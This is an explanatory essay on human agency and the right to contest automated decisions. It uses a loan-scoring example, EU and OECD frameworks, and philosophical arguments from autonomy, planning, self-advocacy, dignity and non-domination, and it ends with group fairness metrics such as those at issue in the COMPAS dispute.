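# Human agency in automated decision-making and the right to challenge a machine's decision

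## How an automated decision is made, and whose agency is at stake

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to check benefit claims and online platforms to suspend accounts. Some of the systems learn from data and others apply rules that people wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' handling of personal data, includes both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the company or public body that uses the system and answers for the outcome.

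Laws and ethics codes on automated decisions put great weight on human agency, meaning a person's capacity to form aims, act on reasons and affect what happens to them. A common way to protect it is to give people a right to challenge the decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. What such a right can achieve depends on how the decision was made and what the people involved are able to do.

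### From a record to a refusal

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 4 × missed payments

The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 44 and one missed payment on record scores 22 − 4 = 18, so the lender refuses the loan.

Real credit models have many more inputs, but the steps are much the same. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets them out formally. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which it cannot observe. So it collects features, measurable facts that tend to accompany repayment, and it has these only as somebody recorded them. A model p̂ turns the recorded features x̃ into an estimated probability of repayment. The lender picks a threshold τ and approves the application if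 p̂(x̃) > τ. In the example, x̃ is the pair (44, 1), the score corresponds to the probability, and the cut-off of 20 corresponds to τ. Finally, the lender issues a contract or a letter of refusal.

The refusal can go wrong at any of these steps. If the missed payment in the record belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant's true features are (44, 0), the score should have been 22, and the lender has refused a person who passes its own test. A badly designed form can do similar damage even when every entry is true. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for state-provided caregivers. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee, which was literally correct but defeated the purpose of the question.

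Barocas and his co-authors distinguish three origins for the model's weights. A credit committee may have written them into a policy that programmers then turned into code. The lender may have fitted them to its loan officers' past decisions, so that the formula imitates the officers. Or it may have fitted them to past borrowers' repayment histories, in which case the data determine the weights, but people still choose what to predict and which inputs to allow. The likely mistake is a coding error in the first case, an old prejudice of the officers in the second, and a set of past borrowers who do not resemble the present applicant in the third.

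No data can show that 20 is the correct cut-off. With a cut-off of 18, the same applicant with the same record would get the loan. In choosing a cut-off, the lender decides how many applicants who would have repaid it is willing to turn away in order to avoid those who would not. Philosophers call this accepting an inductive risk, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical choice that the decision-maker must make. Even with perfect records and the best possible model, a lender would refuse some people who would have repaid, because some applicants with a low probability of repayment do repay.

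### Where a human can stand

Every automated decision depends on people's earlier choices about the inputs, the cut-off, and the weights or the data behind them. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews proposals to let affected people argue over those choices while developers are still making them. Such arguments can change the formula for everyone, but they cannot deal with one applicant's misrecorded payment, because nobody knows about it yet.

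A person can also make the decision after seeing a software-generated score, with the power to depart from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes one example, the screening of child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software calculates risk scores for every child associated with a report and shows the highest to a call worker. The worker, who also has the historical records and the caller's account, decides whether to open an investigation. During the study period, 92.5% of reports had a score; the county had too little information to score the rest. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed in out-of-home care reaches a set cut-off, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated, but not to open an investigation.

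A human may also come in after the decision, when a refused applicant asks somebody to look again. In other cases no human is involved, because software sends the refusal and the lender has no channel for complaints. People in the field often speak of a "human in the loop". *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies the phrase to any design that builds in human oversight, intervention and collaboration. An applicant cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the human can change anything.

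It helps to sort decisions by how much the person contributes. The lender's formula could serve in any of the following ways.

- **Solely automated.** The software calculates 18 and sends the refusal. No employee sees the case.
- **Advisory.** A loan officer reads the score along with the rest of the file and may approve the loan at 18.
- **Nominally human.** An officer clicks "confirm" on every score below 20. A person has signed the refusal without influencing it.

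In law, a decision is solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved, which means exercising real judgement rather than routinely approving a machine's output. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU guidelines, under which a company that routinely applies machine-made profiles is still making solely automated decisions if nobody really influences the result.

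Full automation appears to be the exception, at least where it has been measured. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of firms that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the technology news site The Stack, 55% of the AI uses surveyed involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with humans handling critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. These percentages count uses rather than decisions, so a fraud filter that handles a million payments counts the same as a tool that ten employees consult. The figures date from late 2024, and the two authorities have been collecting newer ones, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

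Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, finds the same pattern in migration and asylum, where systems mostly assist officials. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave more scrutiny to applicants at the higher levels. When two campaigning organisations challenged this in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. That may have been accurate, but applicants could still face closer scrutiny because of their nationality.

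Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but not for everyone. For example, a lender might have its officers review every application that scores between 10 and 20 but let software refuse anything lower, so an applicant who scores 9 would be refused without human review.

### The applicant's agency and the reviewer's

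The applicant needs to understand the refusal, answer it, contest it if it is wrong, and plan what to do next. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Agency* lists what this requires in practice: decision rights, usable controls, an explanation, and a way to appeal or override the outcome. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it, which matters even when there is nothing left to do.

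Two American cases show different obstacles to challenging an automated decision. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background report attributed to her a drug charge against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. She learned what the charge was and so knew what she had to disprove, but some of the companies that held the false record refused to correct it. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident had left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her building's manager screened him with a product called CrimSAFE and turned him down after it reported a disqualifying criminal record, with no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had no convictions, but Arroyo could not contest the report because nobody had told her what he was accused of.

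The manager in the Arroyo case made the decision and presumably could have made a different one, yet had almost nothing to judge by. This is a failure of the official's agency, which Wagner (2019) examines in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. Wagner offers seven criteria for telling a real human decision from what he calls quasi-automation, in which the person only rubber-stamps the system's output. The official should have enough time, suitable qualifications, support in doing the work, all the relevant information, and the authority to change the outcome, and should regularly use that authority. The system should fit the operator more than the operator has to fit the system. Heavy personal liability is a warning sign, since it suggests that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame. Many arrangements look doubtful on time alone. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border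 agency, that gives an average of 12 seconds for a guard to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. The EDPS adds that officials with formal authority may still hesitate to overrule a system because they fear it will turn out to have been right.

Protecting the official's agency doesn't necessarily protect the applicant's. In the earlier example of the score of 18, the missed payment could be a mistake in the record. Lender A employs a well-trained reviewer with time, the whole file and the power to approve, but tells applicants only that it has declined them and accepts no replies. The reviewer finds one missed payment in the file and a score that follows correctly from it, and confirms the refusal. Only the applicant knows that the entry is false, and the reviewer doesn't ask them about it.

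Lender B, by contrast, sends the applicant the formula, the data and an address for objections. The applicant spots the error and sends in a bank statement, but the employee who receives it can neither correct the record nor override the score. The applicant understands the decision, but the lender still refuses the loan because no one on duty can change the rule behind it.

Lender C has no reviewer, but it lets applicants correct their data with documents from their bank and then recalculates the score. The applicant's score becomes 22, and the loan is approved. That applicant has exercised real agency without an official's help. However, this works only for errors the lender foresaw when it designed the form. An applicant who missed a payment while in hospital has nowhere on the form to explain this, whereas a loan officer could at least listen.

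Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that adding a human can even make the applicant's task harder. Disproving the missed payment is enough if the formula alone decides, but if an officer made the final decision, the applicant also has to find out how the officer interpreted the score, because the officer may have had another reason to refuse or may already have discounted the missed payment.

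Agency is different from autonomy, consent and control, though they are easy to confuse. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values. Agency is broader. In an example from Rubel and colleagues, a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint acts, but hardly autonomously. Consent is permission, and agreeing to a credit check gives an applicant no power to respond to the result. Control is the power to decide the outcome, which the lender keeps however well the applicant can argue.

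### Oversight, review, contestation and recourse

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can step in before or while its outputs take effect. For example, an employee might watch the day's scores and halt the software when refusals suddenly double. The EDPS considers this the stage at which a person can make the most difference, because the harm has not yet happened. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

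In human review, a person who can change a decision re-examines it after it has been made. Each review covers one case and usually starts after the decision has affected the applicant.

Recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and changing one's own circumstances so that the next decision is different. With the missed payment still on file, an income of 48 would bring the applicant to exactly 20, so the lender might advise earning €4,000 more. That advice is useful if the record is right, but if it is wrong, the applicant would be working to make up for a payment he or she never missed.

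Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong and asking the decision-maker to reverse it. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial, since a lender may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. Accounts differ on what a proper response to a challenge must include. For Huang and Grote, the applicant may be asking for a review, a correction or just a rerun of the procedure, so Lender C's recalculation would be enough. Alfrink and colleagues, drawing on legal scholarship, want the decision-subject to exchange arguments with a human who can say why the decision was justified. On that stricter view, Lender C corrects errors but does not offer contestation, and neither does a reviewer who rechecks the file without discussing it with the applicant.

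The applicant also needs some evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. A bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time should also meet the higher standard, because the lender's own formula gives 22 without the missed payment.

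## Why agency is put first: the frameworks and the philosophical arguments

In April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which sets out seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI). The first is "human agency and oversight", which says that AI systems should empower people and let them make informed decisions. The requirements rest on four ethical principles. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists respect for human autonomy first among them, followed by preventing harm, fairness and explicability (openness about what a system does and why).

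The experts listed agency first, but they wrote that they intended no hierarchy among the four principles, whose order follows that of the matching rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also gave the seven requirements equal importance and expected principles to give way to one another at times. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), an online summary, cites their example of predictive policing, where preventing harm can conflict with autonomy. Some rights allow no such balancing, but the experts' example is human dignity, not autonomy.

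In one passage the experts go further and say that user autonomy should be central to how a system works. They connect this with the right to avoid solely automated decisions. Yet they treat the ability to contest a decision as the procedural side of fairness, so an applicant's challenge to a refused loan would come under fairness.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published its own principles a month later, and the G20 governments adopted them. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two texts and found no major difference, though the European one is clearer and more detailed. The OECD used a different order, with inclusive growth and well-being first and human-centred values second. It covered challenges to a system's outcome under transparency, as one of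 the reasons for giving people information.

Australia's government chose well-being as the first of its eight voluntary AI ethics principles, also from 2019. Autonomy falls under the second, human-centred values. Under the seventh, contestability, people should have a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them. Because contestability is a separate principle and not just one reason for transparency, a company can't meet it only by being transparent.

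The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lists human dignity and individual autonomy first among its principles, but it doesn't rank them above equality, privacy or reliability. The duty to give people enough information to contest a decision is in a separate chapter on remedies.

All four texts put agency or autonomy at or near the top of their values, but it doesn't override the other values in any of them. Their drafters also disagree about which value is served by challenging a decision. The arguments for why agency should be central come from philosophers, not from these texts.

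### What it would mean for agency to come first

Agency could be the organising principle of this field in three different senses, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Agency could be the value that justifies the others. On this view, a lender's formula should be accurate only because wrong scores spoil people's plans and lead to treatment they have good reason to reject.

Putting agency first could mean that it takes priority whenever it conflicts with another value. A lender that ranked agency this way would keep its appeal procedure even if abolishing it led to fewer wrongful refusals. Few people defend this view without qualification. Bhorat comes fairly close in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, arguing that people should "sit at the apex of decisions that materially affect them", but still describes the right as a qualified one. Part of Bhorat's reason is that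 people learn to make good choices by making them, so a society that automates moral and political decisions would get worse at both.

Agency could instead come first because it makes the other values enforceable. In the example of the misrecorded payment, only the applicant knows that the record is false, so a rule requiring lenders to use accurate data doesn't help until the applicant can object. On this view, the other values depend on agency, but agency need not be worth more than they are.

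### Rules a person could endorse

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the most direct argument that automated decisions are fundamentally a problem about autonomy.

1. People can work out what matters to them and steer their lives by it, which makes them a source of value.
2. Respecting them therefore means treating them only in ways that they could reasonably endorse.
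3. People could not reasonably endorse some decision systems, such as an unreliable one with a great deal at stake.
4. So using such a system on them is wrong, and wrong because of what it does to their autonomy.

Whether people could endorse a system depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. Schools in Tennessee, for example, rated teachers with software that used pupils' test results. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, subjects with no such tests, so the schools rated them on results in other people's subjects. Both had excellent records, but when their schools' overall results dropped, Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner lost her chance of tenure. The scores were a poor measure of their teaching and depended on work that wasn't theirs,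 and their livelihoods were at stake.

Feminist philosophers have long objected that autonomy is a poor foundation because it pictures people as isolated choosers without families or communities. Rubel and his co-authors consider this criticism clearly correct about older theories, and in their own account autonomy depends partly on social circumstances. A person must be able to reflect and have values that are authentically their own, but they also need circumstances in which they can act on those values. In one of their examples, an employer values an employee's work so much that it keeps promoting others to management instead, and the employee comes to feel that the management jobs weren't attractive anyway. Nobody has coerced or deceived the employee, but limited opportunity has shaped what they want. Something similar could happen to a person who stops applying for loans after several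 refusals.

In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill agrees that the Tennessee system was wrong, and for the reasons given, but argues that the four considerations show this without a theory of autonomy. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would also object to high-stakes decisions that rest on unreliable scores, as would a virtue ethicist, who asks what good character would lead one to do. Hill also offers a counterexample to the idea that an act is permissible only under principles everyone could endorse. Suppose a machine rules the last survivors of a nuclear war and will kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. Nobody could then reasonably endorse a common principle, yet it would still be permissible to hug someone.

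The counterexample is far-fetched, and Hill accepts that a principle can fail in strange cases and still work in ordinary ones. The point about redundancy is more damaging, and Rubel and his co-authors have no full answer to it. They say that they assume the value of autonomy and that a reader who rejects this assumption probably won't find the book persuasive. But Hill's alternative is to condemn a system when it is wrong by common sense and under every plausible moral theory. That covers the Tennessee scores, which were bad by any standard, but it doesn't settle cases where the theories conflict. Suppose an equally unreliable system raised pupils' results so much that the gain outweighed the harm to a few wrongly dismissed teachers. A consequentialist could approve of it, but on the autonomy view those teachers would still have a complaint.

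If the argument works, agency justifies other values, because reliability and evenly shared burdens matter as conditions of a system that people could endorse. It doesn't follow that agency outweighs other values whenever they conflict, and the three philosophers write that autonomy is not the only relevant value.

### Planning a life

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, begin with the fact that people make long plans. Someone might need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of the steps in such a plan, and a refusal at one step blocks all the later ones. It makes little sense to begin such a plan without some confidence that one could get a bad decision reversed, so people who live under these systems need a dependable way to do that.

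Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this "recourse", by which they mean any systematic way of getting an unfavourable decision reversed, not only by changing one's own circumstances. They value having this power as well as using it. They draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who observed that some goods consist in the reliable supply of others. A friend, for example, is someone who would help if things went badly, and having such a friend is valuable even when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, an applicant who knows that a wrong refusal can be corrected is better off even before any refusal.

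This matters most to people with little to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study of drivers in New Jersey whose licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of these drivers, 42% said they had lost their jobs. Of those, 45% could not find another job, and 88% of those who did reported lower pay. A wealthier driver could have hired a car and driver or waited out the suspension.

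Advice on how to get a different decision goes out of date. If the advice is to get a degree, the lender or employer may be using a different model by the time the applicant graduates. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) used theory and experiments to show that even methods designed to be robust can fail over time unless the world stays the same, which they consider unlikely. In the earlier loan example, a refused applicant with one missed payment would reach the cut-off of 20 by raising their income to €48,000. If the lender has raised the cut-off to 22 by the time they do, it will refuse them again, even though they followed its advice.

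The finding weakens the case for the advice, but it doesn't refute the argument that people need to be able to plan. If anything, it shows that telling people what to change isn't enough. A lender could, for example, promise to honour its stated terms for two years and bear the risk that conditions change in that time. Another objection is that planning needs only predictability. If the lender published a formula that never changed, people could plan around it without any right to challenge its decisions. But this would help only people whose records are correct. The applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment could know the whole formula and still be unable to predict the refusal.

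The planning argument mostly supports agency as a means of enforcement, because the power to reverse decisions makes people's access to housing, credit and work more secure. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer a version for followers of Kant, who base human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. If recourse lets people exercise that capacity, agency is part of the justification too. Agency does not automatically outweigh other values in either version.

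Huang and Grote describe a related view from the philosophers Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, who start from capabilities, meaning people's real options for living in ways they value. On this view, advice to take an unpaid internship is worth little to somebody who can't afford to work for nothing.

### Speaking up for oneself

Planning concerns the future, but people also want to answer for themselves when a decision has gone against them and to have some influence on the rules. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) combines these aims in the idea of informed self-advocacy and bases a right on it. It uses the example of Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest, try and execute without telling him the charge. He could not have followed rules he didn't know, and he could not show that he was innocent.

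Vredenburgh's argument rests on a theory that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not burden others too much. Vredenburgh argues that the interest in self-advocacy is important wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Those in charge can impose duties and hand out benefits, yet they know little about the people affected. An opaque system, whether software or paperwork, prevents the people affected from correcting those in charge. Explanations are therefore necessary, and Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers can give them without too great a burden.

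Evidence of wrongdoing may not be an adequate substitute for an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint, even though Behm had no explanation for the rejections. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in his position could have done the same, because without a lawyer in the family they would not have known they could object to a "red" score.

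The main objection is cost. An explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what they need in order to object, while a full one would be useless to anybody who can't hire an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person might solve this, but the decision-maker would have to pay for it and collect more data about everyone. Vredenburgh replies that people are owed only the general rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help, and that this is often enough. One example is an Australian scheme that searched for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the worker earned nothing, and would calculate that the worker owed money. Anyone who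 knows the rule can see the mistake without examining the software.

Other critics accept that people have a right to explanation but doubt that it is grounded in self-advocacy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they find out about people and how they act on it. On this view, a lender that never properly considered an application has wronged the applicant, even if the applicant had no wish to complain. Someone who accepts this argument will focus on the decision-maker's conduct and treat the applicant's power to respond as one remedy among several.

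Self-advocacy supports agency mainly as a means of enforcement, since Vredenburgh wants people to be able to correct mistakes, hold officials to account and influence the rules. It doesn't support the stronger claim that agency should take priority in every conflict, because the theory of rights behind it limits the burden a right can place on other people.

### A hearing for a responsible person

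A fourth argument, from legal philosophy, concerns how an official should treat someone while applying a rule to them. Lon Fuller argued that governing people by rules presupposes that they can understand the rules, follow them and answer for what they do. Governing them by secret or incomprehensible rules therefore insults their dignity as responsible agents. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano quote Joseph Raz's remark that respecting people's dignity involves treating them as able to plan their future.

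Jeremy Waldron put more weight on the hearing itself. He argued that people have their own view of how a rule applies to them, and that an official who decides without listening treats them much like a stray dog or an unsafe building. So anyone who applies a rule to a person owes that person a chance to speak. Whether the listener must be human is a separate dispute.

Waldron's view gives agency a value that the other arguments don't fully capture. The applicant who missed a payment while in hospital has no error to point out, because the record is accurate. They may have no influence on the rule and no plan that depends on this loan. But they can still explain what the missed payment means, and on Waldron's view the lender would wrong them by refusing to listen.

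One objection is that Fuller and Waldron had in mind officials who tell people what they must do or hold them responsible for what they did, and a lender does neither. A credit score estimates the chance of repayment, and a bank that declines a risky loan no more accuses the applicant than an insurer accuses a homeowner whose house stands on a flood plain. This objection seems right for many commercial decisions, which limits the argument's scope. The argument is much stronger for decisions that involve an accusation, such as a notice of welfare fraud or a suspended account. Credit is somewhere in between, because a missed payment is something a person did or failed to do, and lenders treat it as a sign of character as well as a statistic.

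The argument from dignity comes closest of the philosophical arguments to giving agency priority. The European experts refused to let human dignity be weighed against other goods, and if dignity requires a hearing in serious cases, no saving in money or gain in accuracy could justify abolishing hearings altogether. But this sets only a minimum, so a public body can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million euros on longer hearings or on better data.

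### Power that depends on goodwill

A lender might always correct its mistakes when customers ask, though nothing obliges it to. Pettit would say that its customers still lack freedom in the republican sense, which requires that nobody be able to interfere with a person's choices at will, however kindly they behave in fact. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021), illustrate the idea with a woman who may vote only if her husband permits it. He does, but her vote depends on his continued goodwill. A legal right to vote would end that dependence, and a right to challenge does the same for the lender's customers.

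Small exercises of arbitrary power can also matter more when they are repeated. Rubel and his co-authors describe how New York police stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Officers frisked about half of the people they stopped and found no weapon in 98.5% of the frisks. The share of stops for which they named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. A single stop takes a few minutes and might seem minor, but people who could expect to be stopped at any time, most of them Black or Hispanic, went about their lives at the discretion of the police. A fraud filter that occasionally blocks a payment by mistake also does little harm each time, but a customer who can never find out why, or object, is in a comparable position.

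A formula removes the loan officer's discretion but not that of the people who set the cut-off at 20. Defenders of automation can fairly reply that this still reduces arbitrary power, since an officer may be in a bad mood or dislike an applicant's accent, while the formula gives everyone with the same record the same score. But the people who set the cut-off could raise it tomorrow without asking anyone. A regulator could restrain them, in some ways better than thousands of separate complaints would, but an applicant whose case the regulator never looks at would still depend on somebody else's attention.

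The argument also has a gap, since a voter who uses a wheelchair and finds only stairs at the polling station is not dominated by anyone but is still not free to vote. Rubel and his co-authors conclude that people need effective agency as well as freedom from domination. For automated decisions, that would include forms that people can understand and enough time to complete them. They also accept that the public interest can outweigh freedom, as in public health rules. Agency is therefore again a means of enforcement, because a right to challenge lets people insist on protections that had depended on goodwill.

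### Reasons that citizens could accept

Public bodies owe reasons to everyone they govern, including people whose applications succeeded. According to Huang and Grote, Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms, arguing that decisions should rest on common principles rather than "hinging on controversial propositions which citizens might reasonably reject". Huang and Grote also cite Seth Lazar's concern that opaque models make it hard to tell whether an institution is using its power legitimately. Citizens are entitled to judge how the state treats them, and they can do so only if it gives reasons they could accept. A public agency must therefore be able to justify any model it uses with such reasons.

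But such a justification concerns the model as a whole, which is why Huang and Grote separate it from contestability. Developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable and properly chosen, with experts to check them, while contestability leaves the affected person to find the error in one decision. An agency could publish an excellent defence of its fraud model and still give no help to someone whose file contains another person's income. One possible answer is that citizens accept a rule on the understanding that officials will apply it correctly, and individual challenges help to find out whether they do. Some philosophers go further, holding that justifying a decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision.

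This argument rests partly on agency, because it holds that citizens are owed reasons as people who can weigh them. However, it must be combined with the other arguments to support an individual right to challenge a decision. It is also weaker when applied to private companies, which don't govern anyone and ordinarily don't have to defend their business decisions to the public.

### Other values in first place

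The simplest rival view is that what matters is getting decisions right and leaving people better off. Its supporters can point to the history of credit. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, describes how lenders once relied on written accounts of an applicant's character and later switched to point scores. In a very simple system, everyone might start with 800 points and lose 25 for each late payment. Lenders can compare these scores far more easily than stories about why the payments were late. Advocates praised the new scores as cool and objective. But the early ones shut out tens of millions of people, partly because nobody could build a repayment history without first getting a loan. Many of those people could have repaid. Advocates of machine learning proposed to solve this by using many more kinds of data. An applicant who gets a loan as a result has gained something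 that no right of appeal would have given them.

People who put welfare first can still value appeals, but only for their results. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 300 of every 10,000 applicants and allows no appeal, while another wrongly refuses 500 but lets them appeal. The second system is better if appeals correct 60% of those refusals, leaving 200, but worse if they correct only 20%, leaving 400. The choice depends on how often appeals correct wrong refusals, which can be measured.

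The calculation needs a count of wrong refusals, however, and some errors are visible only to the person who suffers them. If nobody can complain, those errors aren't counted, and a system without appeals looks better than it is. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on what a right decision is. Pasquale notes that a borrower who keeps paying interest and late fees may be more profitable than one who repays on time, even if the first eventually defaults. A model could be very accurate at finding such borrowers and make them worse off. Pasquale adds that economic studies of data rights tend to quantify the costs and only occasionally discuss the benefits. The welfare view may therefore be correct in principle but still need people to have a say before anyone can apply it.

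Equality competes with agency in a different way from other values. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. A defendant could receive a full explanation and a patient hearing without learning this, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Individual rights can even widen inequality if people need a lawyer in the family to use them, as Kyle Behm did. People who put equality first would therefore rather spend money on auditing the whole system than on large numbers of individual appeals.

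Rubel and his co-authors can answer that people couldn't reasonably endorse a system that burdens one group more than another, which is why relative burden is one of their four considerations. But Hill's objection applies here too. The unequal burden explains what is wrong with COMPAS, and it is unclear what the reference to endorsement adds. Equality seems to matter in its own right, and the case for agency as the foundation of everything else is weakest here. The case for agency as a means of enforcement is also somewhat weaker, because no individual defendant could have detected the problem.

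Pluralists conclude that no single value is central. They hold that accuracy, equality and agency all matter, that none reduces to another, and that which should prevail depends on the case. This view probably describes the frameworks best, since they treat their requirements as equal and accept trade-offs. Critics usually object that pluralism gives no guidance when values conflict, but hardly anyone wants to follow a theory that ranks agency first. Pluralists have no reason to reject the claim about enforcement. They can hold that accurate records matter for their own sake and that people must be able to object, because otherwise nobody would discover the errors.

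### Human officials and the double standard

Loan officers and caseworkers often explain their decisions badly, if at all. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and natural science policy, without good reason. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Huang and Grote report that critics of this kind also worry that if the law demands more of software than of people, institutions may choose worse methods because those methods are less strictly regulated.

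Vredenburgh would hold people and algorithms to the same demand for explanation. Kafka wrote about a bureaucracy, and the argument from self-advocacy applies to any institution with enough power over people, whatever its methods. Some laws already require explanations for human decisions. British employers must, in certain circumstances, give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks, and official guidance tells them to have clear disciplinary rules and to record why they acted. Vredenburgh also thinks explanations are easier to provide when software makes the decision, since computer scientists have tools for extracting a model's general rules, and concludes that the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as the one for people.

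The reach of an automated error can justify somewhat stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants who get that officer, and a refused applicant may do better at another branch. A mistake in a formula affects everyone the formula scores, and if several lenders buy the same product, changing lenders won't help. This doesn't make a human refusal more acceptable to the applicant, because somebody else's missed payment does the same damage whether software or an officer relied on it.

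The objection therefore succeeds against the view that automation creates the right to challenge a decision. It does not defeat the arguments from planning, self-advocacy and arbitrary power, because they do not depend on automation. If, as those arguments suggest, what matters is how much power a decision-maker has over a person and how much that person stands to lose, then a right limited to solely automated decisions, like the one in Article 22, excludes many people with an equally good claim.

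## How agency relates to fairness, accuracy and robustness

A refused loan applicant who calls the decision unfair may mean that the lender treated her worse than it treats other people, or that it treated her worse than it should have, regardless of how it treats anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first complaint comparative and the second non-comparative, following Joel Feinberg's distinction about justice. Computer scientists mostly check systems for fairness with comparative tests, which compare groups. A right to challenge a decision mostly helps people with non-comparative complaints.

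### Fair to groups, unfair to a person

The best-known group tests come from the dispute over COMPAS. The news site ProPublica called it unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have received a high score. Defenders of COMPAS answered that Black and white defendants with equal scores were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect system can almost never pass both tests if the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs.

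Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 people in group A but only 600 in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 80 | 240 |

In both groups, 90% of approved applicants repay and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid, so an approval or a refusal carries the same information about a member of either group. But the lender refuses 10% of the good borrowers in group A (80 of 800) and 40% of those in group B (240 of 600).

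Philosophers disagree about which comparison matters. Brian Hedden argues that the only statistical test fairness demands is calibration, which means that a score of 70%, for example, should correspond to an actual frequency of 70% in every group. The encyclopedia also reports Hu's reply that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that a score calibrated for men and women or for Black and white people won't be calibrated for all the other groups unless it is perfectly accurate.

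A lender could pass both tests perfectly and still give applicants no way to challenge a refusal. Suppose the two groups repay equally often and the lender wrongly refuses 50 good borrowers in each, including the applicant with somebody else's missed payment on her record. If the lender corrected her record but wrongly refused another good borrower in her group instead, the group statistics would stay the same, because they don't depend on which members of the group are wrongly refused.

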